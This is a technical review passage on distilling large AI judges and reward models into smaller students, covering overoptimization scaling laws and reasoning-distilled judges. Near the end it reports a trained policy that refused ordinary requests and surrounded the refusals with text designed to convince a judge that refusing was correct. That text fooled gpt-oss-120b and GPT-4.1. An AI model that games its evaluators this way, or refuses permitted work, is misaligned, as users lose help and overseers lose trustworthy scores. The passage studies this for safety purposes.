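The link between fidelity and performance looks weak for language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On six sets of maths problems, they compared each student's score with how often its final answer matched the teacher's. The rank correlation was negative on all six, between −0.09 and −0.63, but statistically significant on only two. On eight sets of commonsense questions, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. Larger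 students agreed with the teacher less and tend to score better anyway. Size could therefore account for some of the negative correlation, and the results don't show that copying does harm.

The same study compared the wording of the students' maths solutions with the teacher's and found no significant relation between similarity and score on any of the six sets. So if a student copies a judge's written judgments, reasoning that resembles the judge's is weak evidence that the student's verdicts are right.

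Distillation can also distort uncertainty. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, had GPT-2 answer biomedical questions and trained smaller DistilGPT2 students on one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. But in another experiment, the students' answers varied very slightly more, and simple image classifiers kept roughly the teacher's level of uncertainty even when they learned only from its top answers.

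The risk is in close calls, where a student trained on single sampled verdicts may learn a firm preference even though the judge was nearly undecided. Soft labels, like those Lee and colleagues used, avoid this.

Cui and Pei also found that small random changes to DistilGPT2's starting parameters made the resulting students less similar to the teacher and to one another. An agreement figure from one training run therefore describes only that student, and another run on the same labels could produce a different figure.

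### Students trained to judge like GPT-4

By 2023 several groups had trained small open models as judges, often on labels from OpenAI's models, and reported results close to GPT-4's. Each group mostly tested its judge on data similar to what it was trained on. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) ran four of these judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's labels, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's, and Auto-J on a separate collection of preference data. GPT-4 also supplied the reference answers for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so scores on those tests measure something close to fidelity. People supplied the answers for the other two tests, so those scores measure accuracy.

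| Judge | JudgeLM test (%) | PandaLM test (%) | Auto-J test (%) | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

Agreement falls most when the format changes. Prometheus was trained to score one answer at a time. It matched GPT-4 in only 25 percent of cases when asked to choose between two answers, but in 54 percent when it scored each answer separately and the researchers compared the scores. Judges trained to compare pairs did badly at giving scores. Losses were smaller within the pairwise format, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

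Auto-J also serves as a rough version of Stanton and colleagues' control. It was not trained on JudgeLM's labels, yet it agreed with GPT-4 on 78 percent of JudgeLM's test, compared with 82 percent for JudgeLM. Most of JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 may therefore come from general competence at judging.

GPT-4's own results indicate how high a student could reasonably score. The November 2023 version, presumably not the one that made the labels, matched them only 84 percent of the time on JudgeLM's test. On the Prometheus test, its scores correlated with the labels at 0.74, well below the 0.86 that Prometheus achieved. A student can therefore match a judge using a particular prompt more closely than another version of that judge does.

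The students also resembled one another. Huang and colleagues trained three students of their own on each dataset: one that wrote its verdict as text, one that output it directly, and one about 20 times smaller. The small one matched the JudgeLM test labels almost as well as the larger ones did (81 percent against 82), so size mattered little, as with the image classifiers. On the Prometheus test, the three students' scores had correlations of 0.95 or more with one another, but only 0.81 to 0.85 with GPT-4's labels.

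The three students may agree because they learned the same wrong shortcuts, which would make their copying errors nearly identical. Or GPT-4's labels may contain random variation that no student could predict, and the students may agree because each learned GPT-4's typical verdict. Having GPT-4 label the same answers several times would distinguish these explanations, since averaging its scores would raise their correlation with the students' scores only if the second is correct.

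### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges train on a wider mix of formats and subjects. *CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes students with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Much of their training data consisted of judgments by the teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, with the verdicts that contradicted known answers removed, so the students are deliberately imperfect copies. The paper compares them with general models and with other specialized judges, not all of them distilled. The tests include RewardBench, which is older and widely used, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct one of two answers to difficult questions on academic subjects and coding.

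| Model | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J, 7B | 87.1 | 38.1 |
| RISE-Judge, 7B | 88.2 | 40.5 |
| CompassJudger-2, 7B | 91.0 | 63.1 |
| RISE-Judge, 32B | 92.7 | 63.9 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | 93.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B (general model) | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3, 235B (general model) | 84.7 | 66.0 |

Every specialized judge here beats both general models on RewardBench, but none beats Qwen3 on JudgeBench. This continues the pattern from 2024, although CompassJudger-2 shows that a small judge can be less affected. Zhang and colleagues warn that many models have overfitted to RewardBench.

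Differences in difficulty don't fully explain the gaps between tests. Su and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the smaller RISE-Judge got 99 percent of the maths pairs right in RewardBench but only 60 percent in RM-Bench, a newer test. A general reasoning model of similar size, with no special training as a judge, got 87 percent right in RewardBench and 83 percent in RM-Bench.

Some specialized judges also become worse at following instructions. Huang and colleagues found that telling the 2023 judges to focus on one aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, barely changed their results. Among the newer judges, the smaller RISE-Judge scored 44 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 73 percent for the model it started from. CompassJudger-2, whose training also included ordinary instructions, scored 74 percent. A developer who rewrites a judge's instructions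 can't assume that an existing student will respond to the new wording.

Recent papers seldom report how often a student agrees with the judge that taught it, though Liu and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues did not score their 72-billion-parameter teacher, but they compared their students with the majority verdict of three other large models. The smaller student agreed with the majority 78 percent of the time and the larger one 81 percent. The other specialized judges in the comparison agreed with it 70 to 81 percent of the time.

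Su and colleagues compare teacher and student directly, but only on accuracy. Their student scored 86.0 percent on maths, against 86.9 for the specialist that taught it maths, and 73.9 percent on code, against 74.1 for the code specialist. On safety it outscored its teacher, 78.6 percent to 76.4. These scores are weak evidence of how often the student gives the same verdict as its teacher. On safety, the two could agree on anywhere from 55 to 98 percent of cases, depending on how far their mistakes overlap.

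PandaLM may also judge more accurately than its teacher, GPT-3.5. It learned from GPT-3.5's labels, but on its own test set it agreed with human judgments 69 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the version of GPT-3.5 that Huang and colleagues tested. If PandaLM is more accurate, it was correcting GPT-3.5's errors in some of the cases where the two disagreed.

### What an average hides

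A student is most likely to reverse the judge's verdict when the two outputs are close in quality. Suppose the judge's scores for two outputs differ by g, and the student's copying errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s. The chance that the student puts them in the opposite order is

Φ(−g / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = 0.5, the student reverses a gap of 2 points about 0.2 percent of the time and a gap of 0.2 points about 39 percent of the time. If four-fifths of the test pairs have the large gap and the rest the small one, overall agreement is 92 percent, though it is only 61 percent on the close pairs.

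Selecting the best outputs makes close comparisons more common. Two random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 are 1.13 apart on average, but the best and second-best of 100 draws are about 0.36 apart. Reversing one close pair loses little quality, so low agreement near the top isn't necessarily a serious problem. It becomes serious when the student consistently scores one kind of output too high.

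Average accuracy on RewardBench can depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models that had no special training as judges. Without written reasoning, the four-billion-parameter model got 95 percent of the ordinary chat pairs right but only 60 percent of the hard ones. With reasoning, it got 96 and 79 percent. A test on ordinary chat alone would therefore show a gain of one point and miss the 19-point gain on hard chat. A student that outputs only a number may lose similar accuracy on hard cases when it copies a reasoning judge, although this experiment involved no distillation.

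A student's confidence partly indicates where it will fail. Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM on the PandaLM test and selected the half of the cases on which it was more confident, after adjusting for the confidence of the model it started from. JudgeLM was 80 percent accurate on that half and 68 percent accurate on the whole test, so it must have been about 57 percent accurate on the other half.

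A student's confidence is less helpful when the student has learned the wrong cue. Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, which includes pairs where the wrong answer is more polished or longer. On its four sets of misleading pairs, the small judges scored between 17 and 47 percent, while GPT-4 scored 64 to 77 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the small judges chose the worse answer more often than not. On an ordinary test, where better answers are often more polished, a preference for polish would raise their scores.

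### Why these tests do not cover optimized outputs

A search can reach outputs too rare to appear in a test sample. Suppose a developer has the judge check 1,000 of a policy's outputs and finds no large copying errors. The developer can be 95 percent confident only that such errors affect fewer than about 0.3 percent of that policy's outputs. But if the true rate were 0.3 percent, a best-of-1,000 search would include at least one such error about 95 percent of the time. A test would need to be much larger than the search to rule out errors that the search is likely to find.

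This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test and the search draw from the same policy, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. The misleading pairs in LLMBar hint at what a changed policy might write. Such pairs were too rare in ordinary data to spoil the small judges' results, but a policy rewarded for polish and length could learn to produce misleading answers routinely.

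## Experiments with reward models trained to copy a larger reward model

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how far a reward model's scores depart from those of the larger model it was trained to copy, on outputs optimized against the copy. Their experiment is now dated, since all its models came from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 family and the largest had six billion parameters. Later researchers have kept its design but revised some of its conclusions.

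### The 2022 experiment

The gold judge, which took the place of human raters, was a reward model with six billion parameters built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. A policy generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10 percent to measure validation loss, and trained students with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller students that did little better than guessing. They then optimized policies against each remaining student by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold judge.

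Gao and colleagues put the scores on one scale by shifting each scorer's outputs so that the starting policy averaged zero, setting the variance of the gold scores to 1, and rescaling each student's scores to match the strength of the gold judge's preferences.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Choosing from 10 samples, a student with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado, with a student score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with a student score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The student's score rose throughout, while the gold score went up and down. The scores follow smooth curves only when averaged over many questions.

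The experiment cannot measure the gold judge's own errors, such as preferring the pothole when most people would say that the sponge is the right answer. Because the gold score counts as the truth, the experiment records the pothole as an improvement and measures only copying error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people intend would be a further source of overoptimization. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the results transfer poorly to human labels. This second concern is smaller for a student of an AI judge, because its labels do come from a model.

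### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the average gold score under each method. Both formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the student. Broadly, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the researchers used the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence, which is nearly exact when the policy rarely repeats an answer.

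The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is β times that distance. The table gives the location and height of each peak for coefficients chosen for illustration.

| | Best-of-n (α = 0.8, β = 0.16) | Reinforcement learning (α = 0.45, β = 0.15) |
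|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 25 | 403 |

In this example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 samples. It is still 0.93 at 60,000 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit on how far it can optimize, but its gold score falls more slowly after the peak. At twice the peak distance, the gold score is zero under the best-of-n formula and 61 percent of its peak under the reinforcement learning formula, whatever the coefficients.

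The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they could only run a weaker test, fitting the formula to the early part of curves they had already seen and checking it against the rest. That formula also can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula fitted the students' own scores well, so a developer who sees only those scores can't use them to work out where the gold score will peak.

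Later work partly supports the general shape. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which the average true score has only one turning point as selection gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula had half the error of a quadratic one when GPT-4's preferences were used as a stand-in for the truth.

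*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the main trends with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter gold judge and students of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained by PPO against a single student sometimes wrote very long, repetitive answers that received high scores from the student but not from the gold judge.

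### What moves the peak

**Student size.** Larger students led to higher gold scores under both methods. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the student's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of α for every student, so the benefit of size came entirely from a lower β. Small changes in β have a large effect in reinforcement learning because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, cutting β by a tenth moves the reinforcement learning peak from a KL divergence of 55 to 106 and raises the peak gold score from 1.11 to 1.39. The same cut moves the best-of-n peak only from a KL divergence of 6.25 to 7.7 and raises the peak gold score from 1.00 to 1.11.

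Training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, students of every size stayed close to chance. Guessing gives a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693, and students trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Larger students did not need many fewer comparisons than smaller ones to do clearly better than chance, though Gao and colleagues note that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

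The gold judge's labels were consistent, and this lack of noise may have made overoptimization look milder than it would with human labels. Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing overoptimization under best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples, until they flipped a quarter of the labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65 percent against 66), but that replacing people with it could give qualitatively different results on overoptimization. They got closer to human behaviour by using 13 simulated raters and flipping a quarter of the labels. A developer who distils one consistent AI judge is probably nearer to the noise-free case.

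Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between student and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not seem to find the student's flaws sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers expected their formulas to fail for policies capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately.

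Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. A penalized policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence its gold score was no better than an unpenalized policy's, while its student score was higher and therefore more misleading. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues could eliminate overoptimization of a single student with a large enough penalty, but this considerably lowered the policy's final gold score.

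Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when compared at equal student scores instead of equal KL divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak gold score. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

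The reinforcement learning formula also suggests how much a fresh student might help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new student on the current policy's outputs before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The improvement over a single round is βd log k. At the peak in the example, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.11 to 2.64. Gao and colleagues did not test this. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small open models. They found that overoptimization shrank but did not disappear, and that most versions of the method gained little after the third round.

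### Validation loss as a guide to robustness

A large student trained on few labels can reach the same validation loss as a small student trained on many. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two such students would withstand optimization equally well. If so, a developer could use validation loss to predict how well a student will withstand optimization. The researchers compared validation loss with the gold score at n = 1,000 across many combinations of student size and label count, and described the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis.

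The hypothesis would be exactly right if copying errors were independent normal noise. The share of pairs on which the student agreed with the gold judge would then be

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation between their scores, and ρ² would be the fraction of the student's apparent gain that is real (the variance ratio from the Goodhart formula). A student with 75 percent agreement would have ρ² = 0.5, so half of any gain it reported would be real. At 90 percent agreement, the fraction would be about 0.90. Every student with the same agreement would have the same fraction.

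Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared this kind of prediction with experiments. They trained ten reward models from one eight-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, whose scores were treated as the truth, with the other nine as its students. Agreement with the gold model helped to predict how well the optimized policies did, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. But students with similar agreement often led to quite different results, and some lay far from the curve that normally distributed noise would produce. As best-of-n selection got stronger, gold scores hardly fell when the gold model had been trained on unflipped labels, but they fell for nearly every student when 15 percent of its labels had been flipped.

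All ten models were the same size, so this was not distillation from a large model to a small one. In a closer comparison, Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter students on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The student with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses were nearly equal, which makes this a fair test of the hypothesis, and robustness still differed visibly. Five students are too few to show how often this happens, but the result shows that validation loss is not enough to establish that a particular student is robust. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a stronger exception, in which students that agreed more with a gold judge often trained worse policies.

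Wen and colleagues found that for PPO, agreement was a better guide when the preferred answer in each test pair was one the gold model ranked near the top. PPO pushes the policy towards such answers, so a student's mistakes about them do more damage than mistakes about poor ones.

### How far a policy can move on a given amount of data

The 2022 fits left open how much optimization a given number of labels can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a theorem and a new set of experiments. In their model, every possible output has an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a fraction p of these outputs suitable. A developer has M pairwise comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that the average gain in true score can't exceed

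σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two limits, one from the KL divergence and one from the data. For any positive t, a policy within the KL budget can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, which equals σ√(2K) at the best choice of t. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the labels give no information about the rest. Even with a perfect ranking from the labels, a developer could only pick the best of those outputs, and the average maximum of N normal draws grows roughly as σ√(2 log N).

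Suppose σ is 1, p is 1 percent and M is 100,000 comparisons. Beyond a KL divergence of 7.6, the amount of data limits the gain, and no policy can gain more than 3.90. With a million comparisons, the figures are 9.9 and 4.45. Ten times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain by 14 percent and justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). A larger budget can't improve the result and risks letting the policy exploit the student's errors.

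This rule describes growth but doesn't give a developer a number to use. The fraction p loosely represents how far comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and nobody has measured it for a real task. The lower bound is also weaker. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of at least a constant times σ√min{K, log(p√(2M))}. In the example, that logarithm is 1.5, far below 7.6. For a fixed p, the ratio between the two logarithms approaches two as the data grow, but it can be much larger for realistic datasets.

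The theorem agrees with the 2022 best-of-n formula at small KL divergences, where both make the gain proportional to the square root of the divergence. At larger divergences, the 2022 curves turn down, while the 2026 bound levels off. To show that the gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal student whose score for each output is the expected true score given all the labels. Searching harder against such a student never lowers the average true score. A fall in the gold score must therefore come from a student that uses its labels less well than the ideal one. This means the theorem describes the limits set by scarce data but doesn't explain the kind of failure that β measures.

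The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each student on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed policy. They then used the student to select answers by best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. Finally, they looked for a simple function of M that described how this peak grew.

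For the smallest student, a formula of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3 percent for one based on √M and 57.1 percent for one based on M. But a formula based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit very slightly better. With noise-free labels, the tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger students. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns on data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact form.

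These results differ from the 2022 ones in two ways. Gao and colleagues found no tidy relationship between the number of labels and their coefficients, whereas the peak in the new experiments follows a simple curve. That curve fits closely from 600 comparisons up, which makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely. The newer students started from much better pretrained models, which may be why they learned something from so few labels.

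The number of prompts grew along the curve together with the number of labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts, so a developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

The fits also describe the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on setting a KL budget rests mainly on the theorem. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of the same 8,192 answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and both methods can only choose among answers that the starting policy wrote. Best-of-8,192 can reach a KL divergence of about 8 at most, while reinforcement learning in the 2022 experiments took policies far beyond that.

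## Experiments with small judges trained to copy a large judge

The gold judge in the 2022 experiment was a reward model that output a number with no explanation. Developers now often copy large language models that reason before giving a verdict. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues published the most direct test so far of this practice. They kept the 2022 design but used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained small language models to copy it. A student's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted how well policies trained against that student performed.

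### How the experiment worked

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. OpenAI released the model with open weights, so a student can learn from its reasoning. The judge scored answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and model-written answers, but only those from a varied pool of models. Its instructions prioritized precise execution of the user's request. They also required very low marks for any answer crafted to win a high score, because policies in a preliminary experiment had produced such answers.

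The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Students without reasoning learned only the gold judge's scores, while reasoning students also learned its reasoning. The largest reasoning student had 8 billion parameters because reasoning students took more compute to train and run. The researchers measured agreement on 738 held-out examples from the same collection, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

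They then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on about 117,000 other instructions. The reward was the student's expected score,

s = Σ x · p(x)

where x runs from 0 to 9 and p(x) is the probability that the student gives to each score. A student that gives probability 0.7 to an 8 and 0.3 to a 9 therefore awards 8.3, which is a finer signal than a whole number. At intervals during training, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out instructions, but the policy never received those scores.

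A full run with a reasoning student took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, or roughly 7,700 GPU-hours, which may be why the study has so few policies.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

The students learned to copy the large judge well on ordinary answers. Training raised the agreement of Qwen3-14B without reasoning from 41.7 to 87.8. It also closed most of the gap between students with and without reasoning.

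Most policies trained against a non-reasoning student eventually got the maximum score of 9 from that student. The gold judge's scores for the same policies rose at first and then collapsed. This happened with students of every size, although with larger students the gold judge's scores peaked higher and collapsed later, much as in the 2022 experiment. Since these students can't give more than 9, the unlimited errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed can't have caused the collapse.

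Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning students also received near-maximum scores from their own student by the end of training, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who stopped at step 500 would have seen only a modest improvement.

Reasoning alone was not enough to produce this result. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning students by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them for giving scores close to the gold judge's without showing them its reasoning. The gold judge's scores for policies trained against these students collapsed, as they did for policies trained against students without reasoning.

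| Student | What it learned from | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | Scores | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning | Judge's reasoning and scores | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning | Judge's reasoning and scores | 89.3 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Collapsed |
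| 8B, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Collapsed |

Agreement was nearly the same for the 4B student that learned the judge's reasoning (85.94) and the 8B student that did not (85.99), but their policies moved in opposite directions. The 14B student with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it collapsed.

The differences in agreement are also small in absolute terms. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points (an invented figure), an alpha of 0.859 would correspond to a root-mean-square gap of 1.33 points between student and judge, and an alpha of 0.878 to a gap of 1.23. Both figures are averages over answers that ordinary models wrote. By the end of training, the policies were writing a very different kind of answer, and on those answers one student might nearly match the judge while another might be off by most of the scale.

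The 4B and 8B students with matching agreement are close to a counterexample to Gao and colleagues' hypothesis about equal validation loss. They aren't a strict one, because alpha on scores is a different measure from loss on pairs, and because the 2022 students all learned in the same way, though they differed in size and amount of data. The hypothesis could still hold among students trained the same way. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it fails between training methods, so a developer can't use agreement to decide whether to train a student on scores or on reasoning.

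### What the successful students needed

The judge's reasoning may help students because it contains much more information than the scores. A score from 0 to 9 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 164,000 scores carry at most about 545,000 bits. The 8B student's own reasoning averaged 982 tokens per answer. If the judge's was about as long, students trained on it learned from around 160 million tokens of reasoning. Many scoring rules could fit the scores on ordinary answers but disagree on strange ones. The reasoning narrows the choice because it includes the judge's grounds for each score. Liu and colleagues also conclude that supervising the process of judging can matter more than supervising the result, though they did not test why.

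The length of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b judge at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8B student on the reasoning from each level.

| Judge's effort | Average length of the student's reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort student reached high scores from it sooner and suffered more from reward hacking. Training against the medium-effort student produced stronger policies, especially from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained against high-effort students. Ranking these three students by agreement therefore gave the correct order of outcomes. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers kept only examples on which the judge's decision matched its high-effort decision, which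 left 125,000 examples for the low-effort student and about 165,000 for each of the others.

(The paper gives 85.99 as the agreement of both the medium-effort student and the 8B student trained without the judge's reasoning. This may be a coincidence or a slip. The contrast at 4B, where 85.9 and 85.1 led to opposite outcomes, doesn't depend on it.)

Written criteria passed on some of the judge's thinking using fewer resources. For each instruction, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of things to check, called a rubric, which the 14B student without reasoning received both in training and in use. The rubric raised an untrained Qwen3-14B's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but it added only two points after training and did not prevent the collapse. Knowing what the judge would look for apparently did not replace learning how the judge examined an answer.

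Reasoning did not prevent the decline in policies trained against a student as small as 1.7B parameters. These policies reached a higher peak and declined less severely than those trained against a 1.7B student without reasoning. A model of that size may be too weak to follow the judge's reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B often skipped the reasoning step even when the researchers switched it on.

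A KL penalty made no useful difference. The researchers tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 on the Llama policy, using the 14B student without reasoning to score it, and found similar reward hacking at every weight. They note that this agrees with the 2022 finding. However, they tested only one policy and one student, and a heavier penalty might have kept the policy so close to its starting point that it could neither improve nor collapse.

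### High scores for answers that mislead the judge

Despite the reasoning students' apparent success, the Llama policy consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded the refusals with text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. Liu and colleagues found this pattern across the 100 outputs they inspected.

Such an answer is useless to the person who asked and deserves a score near the bottom of the scale, but gpt-oss-120b scored it near the top. The gold judge's own mistake therefore explains the high scores.

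Students that did not learn the judge's reasoning gave scores close to 9 where the judge gave low scores, so the copying error was large. When students did learn the reasoning, both they and the judge gave high scores, so the copying error was small and judge error made up nearly all of the overrating. Training a better copy therefore changed the source of the overrating but did not remove it.

This also made the failure harder to notice. When the policy was trained against a student without reasoning, a developer who scored the policy's current outputs with the large judge would have seen the problem as soon as those scores began to fall. With the 4B reasoning student, the same check would have shown steady progress until the end of training. The developer would have found the problem only by reading the outputs or scoring them with something outside the chain.

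The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, missed these answers despite its instructions to look for manipulation. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times, changing their format and content and adding rules aimed at this pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist instructions planted in the text it reads.

The policy learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b without ever receiving a score from it. One explanation is that the student acquired the judge's weakness along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to exploit the student's flaws also exploited the judge's. Two other results support this. Policies trained against an untrained Qwen3-4B that reasoned before scoring gained very little with the gold judge, although Qwen3-4B soon gave them higher scores. Policies trained against students that had learned only from scores exploited flaws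 that the gold judge did not share. Outputs that misled the student also misled the judge only when the student had learned the judge's reasoning, and even then not fully at 1.7B.

Another explanation is that many language models have the same weakness. The evidence comes from Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the student or the policy, the benchmark's instructions differ from those in Tulu 3, and the student scored answers rather than comparing them. The eight-billion-parameter Llama policy nevertheless scored 89.6 percent on the 250 creative-writing prompts, on a scale that sets the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 50. This was about the same as DeepSeek-R1 (89.2), higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and slightly lower than o3 (92.4). A 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation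 scored 36.4.

The two explanations are compatible, since gpt-oss-120b could have passed on a weakness that it shares with GPT-4.1. Both are OpenAI models from 2025, so the result doesn't show that the same outputs would mislead newer judges or those from other companies. The transfer was also uneven, as the same policy scored 39.1 on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include programming and maths questions. That is below the o3-mini baseline of 50 and about level with Qwen3-32B.

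A policy trained on comparisons between answers did better on those prompts. Liu and colleagues trained two 8B students to choose the better of two answers. The student that used reasoning agreed with the gold judge's choices 94.8 percent of the time, and the one without reasoning did so 90.0 percent of the time. The policy wrote eight answers to each instruction, and each answer's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, so training took about six times as long as when each answer was scored on its own, and the researchers tried it only with Llama.

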